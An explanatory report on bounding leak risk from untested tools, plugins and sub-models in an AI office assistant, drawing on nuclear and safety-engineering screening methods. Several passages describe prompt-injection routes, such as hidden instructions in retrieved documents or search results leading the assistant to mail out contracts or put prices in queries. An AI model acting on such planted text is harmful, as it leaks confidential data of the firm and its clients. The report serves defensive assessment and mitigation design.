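# Bounding the risk from untested tools, plugins and sub-models in a deployed AI system

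## Untested components and what it means to bound their risk

A deployed AI system is a working product built around an AI model, such as an office assistant, a coding tool or a customer-service agent. The model takes in text and produces text, so the company that runs the product connects it to other software to search the web, open files or send messages. Any part of the system besides the main model is a *component*. Tools are single functions that the model can call, such as a currency converter. Plugins and connectors link the system to another service, such as a search engine or a mail account. Skills are stored instructions for a kind of task. A *sub-model* is another AI model that the system calls for part of the work, such as summarising a long document or routing a question to the right department.

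Developers usually test the main model at length, but the other parts often get far less attention, and an operator can add a connector in an afternoon. A component is *untested* if nobody has measured, in this system, how much it contributes to the harm in question. A search plugin that has worked well for years in another company's product still counts as untested, because the harm depends on what the plugin receives and on what the rest of the system does with its output.

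Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models accept that a risk assessment should cover the architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can foresee it. The code's safety rules, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list access to tools and to other AI models among the sources of risk. An operator who cannot measure all of these parts can still argue that the risk from each is below some figure, called a *bound*.

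### What happens when the model calls a tool

Many systems now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI model in the standard's format. The project's maintainers report close to half a billion monthly downloads of its development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The connectors directory for Anthropic's Claude assistant has over 950 servers (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

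The assistant program, or host, runs one client for each server it uses. The Model Context Protocol architecture page allows the server to be a process on the same machine or a remote service, which another company may run. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input specification for each. The host adds this list to the model's input, alongside the user's request. If a tool looks useful, the model produces a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs; in the project's sample call, the tool is "search" and the input is "otters". The client forwards the message, the server runs the tool, and the host adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its answer or calls another tool.

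A model can call a tool without the user's involvement. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", and it recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse a call. The model also receives text from the server in both the tool's description and its result. A faulty or hostile component can therefore change what the main model does next, even if the main model passed every test on its own. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes one such path, in which an attacker plants a document in the files an assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document during a routine query, and the document's instructions lead the assistant to forward sensitive data to an outsider.

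A call to a sub-model works in much the same way, except that an AI model handles the request. For example, the system sends the sub-model a document and an instruction, and it returns a summary. The main model may never see the original document, and then it can't tell what the summary left out or carried over. Sub-models are also hard to analyse by breaking them into parts. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a neural network does not divide into parts of that kind.

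### An office assistant

In an invented example used throughout, a firm gives its staff an office assistant with a tested main model and three untested components: a sub-model that summarises documents, a search plugin and an email connector. The harm is confidential data leaving the firm. The firm's *risk limit*, the highest rate of this harm that it accepts for the whole system, is 1 in 1,000 tasks.

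Suppose an employee asks the assistant to check a supplier's reputation, summarise the draft contract with that supplier and mail the summary to a colleague. The search plugin sends its query to an outside company, so if the main model includes the contract price in the query, that company receives it. The summarising sub-model may copy a secret clause into a summary that later goes to a client. The mail connector may send the summary to the wrong person if two people share a surname. Some leaks need two components. For example, the search plugin may fetch a web page with hidden instructions to mail out the contract, and the mail connector then executes the resulting call.

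### Why testing every combination is impractical

Because of leaks of this last sort, testing each part separately is not enough, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million possible subsets. A directory of 950 servers contains over 450,000 pairs, even without counting the separate tools on each server. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to work through pairs of system features, since a pair can create a path to harm that neither feature creates alone. For combinations of three or more, they recommend using a catalogue of known and imagined threats instead of going through every case.

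The office assistant's untested parts form only three pairs and one triple, which a patient team could test. The harder problem is that these parts change. Under the MCP specification, a server's set of tools may change over time. A server that declares support for change notices "SHOULD" send them, which in technical standards means this is recommended but not required. Servers now also attach a lifetime to each tool list, but McCaffrey (2026) calls this "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee" in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, current client programs do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

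The rate of change depends a lot on what is counted. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed in some respect within 30 days. Three quarters of the servers he observed often enough to assess never changed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the tools themselves across the version histories of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. They also tested remote servers weekly, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Turnover was even faster among the openly reachable servers in *Exposed by Design* (2026), where 193 of 464 were gone three days later.

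None of these figures measures how often a working tool starts to behave differently while its name and description stay the same, which is what the firm would want to know. Bharti says explicitly that his data do not show live behaviour, so the share of tools that changed could be higher than his 11.9%. A test of a remote tool covers only the version running on the day of the test, and the operator may not learn when that version is replaced. When the tool changes, the main model's test results can also go out of date. When Liu and colleagues gave models simulated but realistic updates of their tools, GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse at its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse. Those scores measure completed work, not leaks, but they show that a model's behaviour can shift without any change to the model.

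Labels are a poor substitute for tests. An MCP tool can carry optional annotations describing its behaviour, but under the specification, client programs are to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Many tools also lack them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) probed 400 servers drawn at random from a census of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of tools lacked safety annotations. Meanwhile, tools that act on outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a study by Stein of 177,436 published tools, summarised in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). An operator has to choose which tools to test and needs a defensible figure for the risk from the rest.

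### Estimates, bounds, stand-ins and default rates

An *estimate* is a best guess at the true rate of a harm, and it may be too high or too low. If a component fails twice in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 2 in 1,000. A *bound* is a figure that the true rate is argued not to exceed, so it has to allow for luck in the trials. A noticeably worse component could also have failed only twice, so the usual statistical bound is higher than the estimate, at about 6 in 1,000.

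Chemical regulators have long distinguished bounds from pessimistic estimates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a bounding estimate of exposure as one higher than the exposure of the most exposed person in the population or, for a lower bound, lower than that of the least exposed. An upper bound lets an assessor state that exposure is "not greater than" the figure. Agency guidance, as reproduced in EPA (2015), describes "high end" risk as a plausible estimate for people above roughly the 90th percentile, so some people may well face a higher risk than the estimate. The guidance tells assessors not to use the term for bounding estimates or worst cases.

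Nuclear engineers use bounds for a purpose closer to the one in this report. A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor adds up the likelihoods of the event sequences that could damage it, but it leaves out some possible contributors. In its guidance, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats bounding analyses as a way to deal with these contributors, though a bound doesn't show how much risk they actually add. The NRC also counts reliance on these analyses as a form of uncertainty about completeness that decision-makers should weigh.

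The other two terms describe where a figure comes from. A *stand-in*, or surrogate, is a tested item whose results an operator uses for an untested one. A *default rate* is a cautious failure rate given to every component in a class, regardless of its individual qualities. A stand-in's results provide a bound only if the operator can argue that the untested item is no worse, or adds a *safety margin*, which is an extra allowance for what is not known. A default rate is a bound only if it is high enough to cover the bad members of the class as well as the typical ones.

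### Conservative with respect to which harm

A bound is conservative if the true risk is no worse than the bound. Whether an assumption gives a conservative bound depends on the harm. Assuming that the search plugin fails on every task is the worst case for a firm worried about lost working time, but it is close to the best case for a firm worried about leaks, since a plugin that never runs sends nothing out. Similarly, assuming that the email connector holds back every doubtful message gives a cautious estimate of its reliability but could badly understate the risk to confidentiality. A "conservative failure rate" therefore has a definite meaning only when the type of failure is specified.

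Wisakanto and colleagues note that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on what an AI system can do, because a failed attempt to draw out an ability does not prove its absence. If testers fail to make the summarising sub-model follow hidden instructions in a document, they can treat their figure for the leak rate as conservative only if their attempts were at least as good as those the system will meet in use.

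Every bound also depends on conditions. A connector may be unable to leak to outsiders while a filter restricts it to internal addresses, but that may change once an administrator removes the filter. A bound must also be low enough to be useful. A leak rate of 100% is a correct upper bound for any component, but it doesn't help the firm decide whether to switch the component on. The firm needs a figure that is safely above the component's true leak rate, but low enough to keep the combined rate for the main model and all components under 1 in 1,000.

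### The rule of three

Direct testing sets the standard of comparison, and a short calculation gives its price. Suppose that a component leaks with the same unknown probability *p* on every task and that the tasks are independent of one another. One task passes without a leak with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tasks in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean trials a tester can ask how large *p* could be before such a run became a surprise. If a surprise means a chance of 5%, the answer solves

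(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is a 95% *upper confidence limit*, which means that the method gives a figure below the true rate in no more than 5% of cases. It does not mean that this particular component has a 95% chance of being better than the limit, because that claim would require an assumption about how common bad components are. The approximation is slightly cautious, giving 3% for 100 trials without a failure, where the exact equation gives 2.95%.

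The firm therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without a leak to show a leak rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. If one leak occurs in those tasks, the limit rises to roughly 1.6 in 1,000. A 20-component system has 190 pairs, so testing each pair on 3,000 tasks would take 570,000 tasks. Testing the triples the same way would take another 3.4 million.

Testers can bound the leak rate in ordinary use by running 3,000 tasks through the complete assistant, without testing each combination separately. A combination that comes up once in 10,000 tasks cannot add more than 1 in 10,000 to the leak rate, even if it leaks every time. But the result holds only for that assembly and that mix of tasks. An attacker who has found the bad combination will trigger it on purpose, and testers have to restart the count whenever a component changes version. The assumptions can also fail within the trial. If testers produce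 3,000 tasks by changing the names in 30 templates, they may have closer to 30 independent trials, which support an upper limit of only about 10%. Testers may also miss a leak and record the task as clean.

### Three ways to bound a component

When such testing isn't feasible, an operator can assume that a component will do the most harmful thing it can on every task, and then isolate it. *Isolation* means setting technical limits on what a component can read, change or send. If the firm's mail system blocks the assistant's messages to outside addresses, the connector cannot email a contract to a competitor, however it behaves. This approach requires no trials of the connector and still holds after any update to it. However, it depends on the block working every time, and it prevents staff from using the assistant to write to clients.

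The firm can also use results from a component that has been tested. For example, it may have leak results for a different summarising model and apply them, with a safety margin, to the one it has installed. The EU code allows something similar for whole models. Under set conditions, and with a wide enough margin for uncertainty, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already passed assessment. This approach works only if the two models are alike in ways that affect the risk being estimated. Two models that write equally good summaries may differ greatly in how readily they follow an instruction hidden in a document.

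The third option is to assign a default rate. The search plugin may be so closed that isolating it would make it useless, and it may resemble nothing the firm has tested, but it still belongs to a class, such as remote search tools from outside suppliers. Surveys of vulnerabilities in MCP servers are one possible source for a class rate. The method is quick, but it treats all members of the class alike, so a default set from the average member will be too low for the riskiest plugins.

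## Listing the components and deciding which to test

To decide which components to test, restrict or cover with a bound, an operator can list every component and the harms each could contribute to, and put a crude but cautious bound on each contribution. It then tests or restricts the components whose bounds take up most of the risk limit, recalculates the total, and repeats until the total is within the limit.

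Owners of nuclear plants face much the same choice when a reactor's risk assessment leaves something out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives them three options. They can extend the assessment, revise the proposed change to the plant so that the missing item no longer matters, or show by a cautious calculation that the item's risk is too small to affect the decision.

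### The component inventory

The office assistant's inventory is short:

| Component | Version | Supplier | Permissions | Data it receives | Callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising sub-model | Fixed copy on the firm's machines | Outside AI developer | Returns text only | Whole documents, including contracts | Main model, for documents and long web pages |
| Search plugin | Remote service with no version number | Outside search company | Sends queries over the internet | Queries that the main model writes | Main model |
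| Email connector | Supplier updates it automatically | Mail software company | Sends mail in the employee's name | Message text, addresses, attachments | Main model |

The version shows whether earlier test results still apply. For the search plugin, the firm can at least record the date of each test and keep a copy of its description. The list of callers shows where one faulty component could affect several kinds of work. The inventory should also include parts that are easy to forget, such as stored skills and any AI model inside a supplier's plugin.

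Under permissions, the firm should record everything a component can reach, which may be more than its job requires. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MCP server runs with the privileges of its host process. It may therefore have access to local files, stored secrets and other services. A currency converter on such a server might be able to read contracts, even though it only needs two currency codes and an amount.

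Each component needs a separate entry for each harm. If the firm also worried about lost files, it would need a second set of bounds, and the order of priority could change. The search plugin, for example, may be a serious leak risk but cannot delete anything.

### A first bound for each component

Let *u* be the share of tasks that a component can influence, and *q* the chance that it causes a leak in such a task. The component then contributes *u* × *q* to the leak rate. With no evidence about *q*, the cautious choice is *q* = 1, which makes the bound *u*. A tool that can influence only 1 in 50,000 tasks therefore takes up at most 2% of the firm's risk limit, but a component that can influence more than 1 in 1,000 tasks has a crude bound above the entire limit. All three of the office assistant's components will surely exceed 1 in 1,000, so the firm has to test them, restrict them or find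 better evidence about *q*.

Counting calls can underestimate *u* because a hostile tool description may affect tasks in which the model never calls the tool. If nobody reviews the descriptions from a remote server, *u* should cover every task in which the host loads them. Past usage is also a poor guide if an attacker can induce the model to call a tool that staff rarely need.

Scanning the code for weaknesses may do little to narrow down which components to test first. Kumar and colleagues ran automated scanners on 222 open-source MCP servers and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them. Their scoring method put most of the servers in its two highest risk bands, so an operator would still have to choose among them. The scans also can't show how often a weakness would lead to a leak in a particular system.

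Ranking components by crude bounds can mislead the firm. Drouin and colleagues warn that conservative assessments exaggerate some contributors and can hide the ones that matter most. The component at the top of the list may just be the one the firm knows least about. Spending a few hours finding out what it does may be more useful than running a long test, and the firm should redo the ranking afterwards.

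### How nuclear engineers screen out small risks

*Screening* means setting an item aside because a cautious bound on its risk is small. Nuclear engineers usually start screening with qualitative arguments. For example, an avalanche cannot strike a plant in the middle of a desert, so the assessment can leave avalanches out. Similarly, a currency converter with no access to documents or conversations cannot leak a contract.

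Drouin and colleagues write that analysts at this stage should not dismiss an accident merely because the plant's staff might step in and stop it. They also should not dismiss a hazard because the plant meets its design rules, since a calculation might still show a risk too large to ignore. For the office assistant, this means the firm shouldn't screen out the email connector because employees can refuse a call to it, or because the supplier holds a security certificate.

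If a qualitative argument fails, analysts can use a quantitative analysis that is either bounding or conservative. A *bounding* analysis assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. A *conservative* analysis gives a higher figure than a best estimate would, but not necessarily the highest. For example, if an accident depends on a staff mistake, a bounding analysis sets the probability of the mistake to 1, while a conservative one uses a pessimistic value below 1. If neither gets the item below the cut-off, analysts can try a more realistic calculation.

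The main American standard for these assessments, from the engineering societies ASME and ANS, lets older plants screen out an external hazard, such as a flood, if it would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. They can also screen out a hazard that occurs less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a 1 in 10 chance of damaging the core when it does. Drouin and colleagues add that these figures must come from a "demonstrably conservative analysis".

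To show that an analysis is conservative, the analyst has to cover the full range of possible effects, use a frequency at least as high as the highest credible total for that range, and fit the analysis to the decision at hand. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a study of broken cooling pipes is not bounding because it considers only breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide, and a smaller or larger break could be worse. They also require a check on milder but more frequent versions of a hazard. A plant may screen out the largest conceivable flood because it is so rare, yet still be at risk from a once-a-century flood. Similarly, a firm that considers only the theft of its whole contract archive could overlook the summarising sub-model, which might leak a single price much more often.

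If an accident would require several people to make mistakes, multiplying their individual error rates quickly gives a tiny probability, which may be too low because the errors can depend on one another. For example, two employees who approve the same email may both trust the assistant's summary of the attachment, so the second approval may add little. Drouin and colleagues suggest using a combined probability of at least 1 in 100,000 unless a detailed study of this dependence justifies a lower figure.

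### Adding up the screened items

Items screened out of testing still carry some risk. In nuclear practice, each accident sequence that analysts drop should account for less than 1% of the core damage frequency from its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together for less than 5%. The combined limit takes precedence, so if the total goes over 5%, analysts have to lower the threshold for single sequences. The combined limit also stops them from splitting one large risk into many small ones that would each pass.

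If the office assistant acquires forty minor tools and the firm leaves each untested, with a bound of 1% of the risk limit (1 in 100,000 tasks), together they take up 40% of the limit. That leaves 6 in 10,000 for the main model and everything else. To keep all forty within 5% of the limit, the firm would need an average bound of 1 in 800,000. Under the rule of three, showing this for a single tool would take 2.4 million trials without a failure, and showing even the 1% bound would take 300,000. The firm therefore has to base bounds this low on how rarely a tool is used or on limits to what it can reach.

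An operator also has to decide whether the percentages are shares of the risk limit or of the measured risk. For older nuclear plants, the cut-off of one in a million per year is 1% of a fixed guideline of one in 10,000. The NRC wants plants with a lower baseline risk to use a lower cut-off. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear Power Plants* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on newer reactors with a core damage frequency of around one in a million per year. Their cut-off falls to one in 100 million, and a simple, cautious estimate of the risk from meteorites is about six times that. The engineers, who work for the reactor maker Westinghouse, argue that the extra analysis does not measurably improve public safety. They propose a somewhat looser cut-off based on the risk from all hazards together. Westinghouse would save work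 under such a rule, but the complaint has some merit. The firm can use a share of the risk limit if it only wants to know whether its assistant meets that limit, but a share of the measured leak rate is more useful for finding out what causes the remaining leaks.

In their work on solar flares, the same engineers use a best guess in a calculation meant to be cautious. From 400 years without a flare above the observed maximum, they estimate the yearly rate of such flares as 0.5/400, and they describe the resulting risk as at the conservative end. But the rule of three, applied to years instead of trials, would give an upper limit of 3/400, six times as high.

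### How screening has held up

Written rules for screening hazards vary a lot between countries. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an OECD survey, found that almost none of the documents it reviewed dealt with uncertainty in screening. Many also gave no reasons for their numerical cut-offs. For a rare hazard, the median, mean and upper bound may differ greatly, so the choice among them can determine whether the hazard is screened out.

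This kind of reasoning failed disastrously at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the original designers planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a port in the same prefecture after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The designers had no records of tsunamis at the site or of earthquakes just offshore, and they treated this lack of data as support for their figure. Earthquakes of around magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological settings, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen off Japan's coast.

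The plant's operator, TEPCO, later reassessed the danger with a standard method from 2002, which assumed that no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur in the part of the Japan Trench off the plant. In 2009 TEPCO estimated a maximum height of 6.1 metres and raised some pump motors. Between 2007 and 2009 it also made a trial calculation without that assumption, placing a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast. This gave a wave reaching about 15 metres, which would flood the main buildings. TEPCO and other utilities asked a society of civil engineers to review the models, but neither TEPCO nor the regulator took interim precautions. The review was still under way on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of about 15 metres knocked out emergency power and cooling equipment together, a common-cause failure, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

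The designers had considered tsunamis but set the bound too low, and later analysts had excluded the most dangerous source by assumption. A stricter cut-off would not have helped, because the estimate they would have compared with it was wrong. A firm makes a similar mistake if it gives the email connector a low bound because there are no leaks in the logs, when there are no attacks in them either. The trial calculation also suggests that if testers get the summarising sub-model to leak far more often than its bound, the firm can restrict it while they check this preliminary result.

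The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design values, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had caused notable damage to safety equipment. It credits Japan's conservative approach to earthquake design and notes that the plant's original design had no comparable margin for floods.

Margins also proved sufficient at the North Anna plant in Virginia. On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake about 18 kilometres away shook the plant harder than its designers had planned for. They had allowed for peak shaking of 12% of the force of gravity for structures on rock and 18% for those on soil. *NRC: Earthquake shook nuclear plant past design limits* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reported differing early estimates of the actual shaking. NRC officials, using preliminary government data, estimated 26% for parts of the plant. The owner, Dominion, used other instruments and estimated that the shaking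 exceeded the design standard by 10% to 20%.

Li and Manoly (2012), two NRC engineers, report in *GI 199 and 2011 Mineral, VA Earthquake Impact to North Anna Nuclear Power Plant* that the earthquake did no significant damage to the plant. Inspectors found hairline cracks in walls, and 25 of the 27 upright storage casks for spent fuel had moved, one by 11.4 centimetres. Damage to transformers cut off the outside power supply, but all four emergency generators started automatically.

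Li and Manoly attribute this outcome partly to the conservative design and partly to the strong shaking lasting only several seconds. A longer earthquake would have tested the margins more severely, so this case is only modest evidence that they were large enough. The design level was also not a true bound, because the original designers had set it at 84% confidence. A Dominion representative explained at an NRC meeting that this meant one in six strong earthquakes could exceed it. The plant relied on strength beyond that level. Before restarting the reactors, Dominion had to prove to the NRC that the earthquake had caused no functional damage to their safety systems.

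### Estimating in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment for AI systems, whose operators have much less data than nuclear engineers, who can often draw on decades of equipment records. Their assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and available actions, and trace how each could lead to harm. This helps them find dangers that a list of familiar failures would miss. For a cautious first bound, an assessor can assume each aspect is at its highest plausible level. For example, the firm could assume that the summarising sub-model is as good at following hidden instructions as any model of its size.

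The assessors then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precise probabilities would be unjustified for new or rare events with little or no history. Bands make it clear that the evidence is limited, but an operator has to be careful when adding them up. Suppose an assessor places each of forty tools in the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The lower ends add up to 40% of the office assistant's risk limit, while the upper ends add up to four times the limit. Only the total of the upper ends is a bound on the risk, provided the assessor chose the right band for each tool.

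The firm can examine the email connector function by function, checking how it looks up addresses and attaches files. A neural network does not divide into such parts, so the firm should treat the summarising sub-model as a single item and test it as a whole. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that an AI system may fail in ways the diagram does not show. A low bound obtained by multiplying the probabilities of five unlikely steps is therefore suspect if the main model could cause the same failure another way.

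### Components that need more than a bound

Some components deserve testing or strict limits even if a rough calculation gives them a small bound, most clearly those that protect against the failures of others. Nuclear guidance calls for special consideration of events that bypass the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material inside. For the office assistant, the equivalent might be a filter on outgoing mail. If the firm relies on the filter to bound leaks from every other component, an error in the filter's bound makes all the other bounds wrong too. The same applies to any tool that can change permissions or install further tools.

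Nuclear analysts may drop a component from their model of a system if it is at least a hundred times less likely to fail than another component whose failure has the same effect. Drouin and colleagues do not allow this if several systems share the component. A sub-model that summarises both confidential contracts and unknown web pages calls for similar caution, because if it processes them together, hidden instructions in a web page could affect how it handles the next contract.

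A component also needs a test, not just a bound, if its contribution to the risk could change the decision and a good test exists. For nuclear plants, Drouin and colleagues require a detailed model of any significant risk for which the NRC has endorsed a standard, unless the owner changes the plan to avoid that risk. They accept a cautious calculation instead only if no such standard exists. The argument for a bound must be stronger when less room is left under the risk limit. If the tested parts of the office assistant already use 90% of the limit, the firm needs much better evidence about the remaining parts than if they use 10%.

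A bound also needs to state when it stops applying. A nuclear plant's risk assessment may leave out tornado damage because barriers would stop flying debris, but that reasoning fails while workers have a barrier removed. Holders of the combined licences used for newer US reactors must upgrade their risk assessments every four years, according to the NRC, but a remote tool may need a new check after every update.

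### What suppliers must disclose

Much of the inventory depends on information that only the supplier has. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires a written agreement between the company responsible for the system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring, but may not include an ordinary office assistant. The article also exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. This exemption leaves a large gap for MCP servers, since Kumar and colleagues describe open-source servers as dominant.

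The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, so it does not oblige suppliers to disclose anything. It recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software and data, monitor third-party resources, and plan for failures in the riskiest ones. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise this framework and similar standards for focusing on organisational processes and tending to defer to model providers' priorities without quantifying risk.

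The firm will therefore have to get most of what it needs through its contracts. It should ask the search company for notice before changes, a way to identify the version in use, the results of any security tests, and a list of the other companies that receive the firm's queries. If the search company refuses to say who receives them, the firm should assume that any confidential detail in a query reaches outsiders, and set the plugin's bound accordingly.

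## Assuming the worst of a component and limiting what it can reach

The firm already assumes the worst about where the search company sends its queries, and it can do the same for everything a component might do. It treats the component as faulty or hostile on every call, works out the worst harm it could cause, and removes permissions until that harm is tolerable. It then tests whether those restrictions hold rather than testing the component.

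### Tracing what a hostile component can reach

The firm starts with direct access, meaning what the component can read, change and send by itself. The office assistant's search plugin runs on another company's computers. It can read only the queries it receives and can't change the firm's files, so it looks fairly safe on direct access alone.

The next step is to trace what the plugin could achieve through the main model, which reads both the plugin's description and its search results. A hostile result might contain an instruction to run a second search that includes the price in the draft contract. If the model complies, the search company receives the price, even though the other two components have worked correctly. The plugin's reach therefore extends to every document the main model can open. Without limits, the firm has to assume a leak in every task the plugin can influence.

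One easily missed route is sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the host's model to write text, so a tool may be able to call the model as well as be called by it. The survey in *Exposed by Design* found 687 tool instances that could run operating-system commands without access controls, and 91.8% of the servers it audited lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. An honest supplier's server can therefore become hostile if an outsider takes it over. The survey covered servers open to the internet, and a large supplier's servers may be better protected.

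The firm then looks for limits that would remove the worst outcomes:

| Component | Worst outcome if hostile on every call | Limit | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search plugin | Receives any document text that the main model puts in a query | A small program builds queries only from the words the employee typed | Searches based on a document's contents |
| Summarising sub-model | Puts secret clauses or false instructions into a summary | No network access, and summaries go only to people who may read the whole document | Summaries for clients |
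| Email connector | Sends any text it receives to anyone | The firm's mail server and network block outside addresses | Mail to clients |

Each limit has to be enforced outside the component it restricts. A hostile email connector could ignore a setting that limits it to internal addresses, so the firm sets that limit on its mail server, which the connector can't override. For the search plugin, the firm also switches off sampling and replaces the supplier's description with its own fixed one. Search results go to a model without tools, so any instructions in them can't determine what the main model does next.

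Even with these limits, employees may type a secret into a request, and the query builder would pass it on, so the firm needs a separate entry for this kind of leak. If the remaining harm is too great, the firm can restrict the component's access further, test the component or leave it out. Assuming the worst overstates the risk from most components, since few plugins are hostile, and staff lose features because of this caution.

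### The same assumption in medical devices, aircraft and cars

Medical device makers have used this reasoning for two decades. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software into classes A to C by the severity of the injury it could contribute to, and stricter classes require more development work. Under the 2006 text, a manufacturer choosing a class had to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail, because there was no agreed way to estimate how often a design error would cause a failure.

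The 2015 amendment kept this assumption, expressed as a probability of 1, but changed which safeguards count. Under the 2006 text, only a hardware safeguard could lower the class, for example from C to B. The amendment lets manufacturers count any safeguard outside the software system, including independent software or a clinical procedure, but not one inside the software they assume has failed.

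The manufacturer still estimates the probabilities of the other events leading to an injury. If an infusion pump's software fails, a mechanical valve may still prevent an overdose, and the manufacturer can estimate how often the valve sticks. The firm can treat its search plugin the same way, setting the probability of hostile behaviour to 100% and estimating only how often the isolation fails.

In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes how to limit a function that is too complex to verify fully, such as a flight controller based on machine learning. A simple monitor watches the complex function, and if the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. Developers apply their strictest checks to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. The 2017 edition covered drones, and the 2021 revision extended the practice to other aircraft.

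Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly recommend placing as little trust as possible in a system's AI parts and guarding them with simpler parts, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. They compare this to earlier methods for using "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems. They also warn that many guards need AI themselves to perceive their surroundings, as when a self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles.

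The office assistant has a similar problem. Whether a sentence reveals a secret depends on its meaning, which is harder to check than a number such as an aircraft's altitude. If the firm uses another AI model to judge this, it has to test that model too. A simpler monitor would check only where a message is going and which document its text came from.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a related concept called *freedom from interference*, which means that a failure in one part can't spread to another and breach a safety requirement. If engineers can show this, software for a dashboard display may share a computer with more strictly developed braking software. Otherwise they have to develop both to the stricter level. They look for interference through shared memory, timing and exchanged messages.

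An ordinary AI assistant would fail this test, because a search result can affect how the model uses the mail connector. Several recent designs are meant to prevent this.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In a *prompt injection* attack, a model follows instructions hidden in text that it was only supposed to read. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, stops such text from choosing the assistant's actions. It builds on a two-model pattern proposed by Simon Willison. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years, and he considered CaMeL an exception.

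Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL assistant to summarise a contract and mail the summary to a colleague. A planning model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but not the contract. It writes a program that opens the contract, has it summarised and sends the summary to the colleague. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contract and writes the summary. Hidden instructions in the contract can spoil the summary, but they can't add a recipient to the program.

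As the program runs, CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from. The operator can set policies that use this record, such as one that blocks sending a contract's text to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing, which confines a program but may permit all email. A hidden instruction could then put sensitive data in a plausible email.

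Without such policies, CaMeL protects the sequence of actions but not the data in them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that untrusted text can still influence what the second model returns, and so the details of a later action. If the program contains a choice between two steps, the text may also affect which one runs. An attacker who can't add a recipient might still change the amount of a payment the employee requested.

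*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can send a separate model a question about the text and restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the operator's rules. For example, an operator may require that both the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from trusted data.

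This guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning secret data can't flow directly to a place where outsiders can read it. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone could infer from timing or from the order in which the assistant calls its tools. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because once the assistant had read something secret, it would effectively be unable to use any tool with publicly visible effects.

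Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which needs no special software, recommends that an unsupervised assistant have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An assistant that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check. The office assistant has all three because it reads web pages, opens contracts and sends mail.

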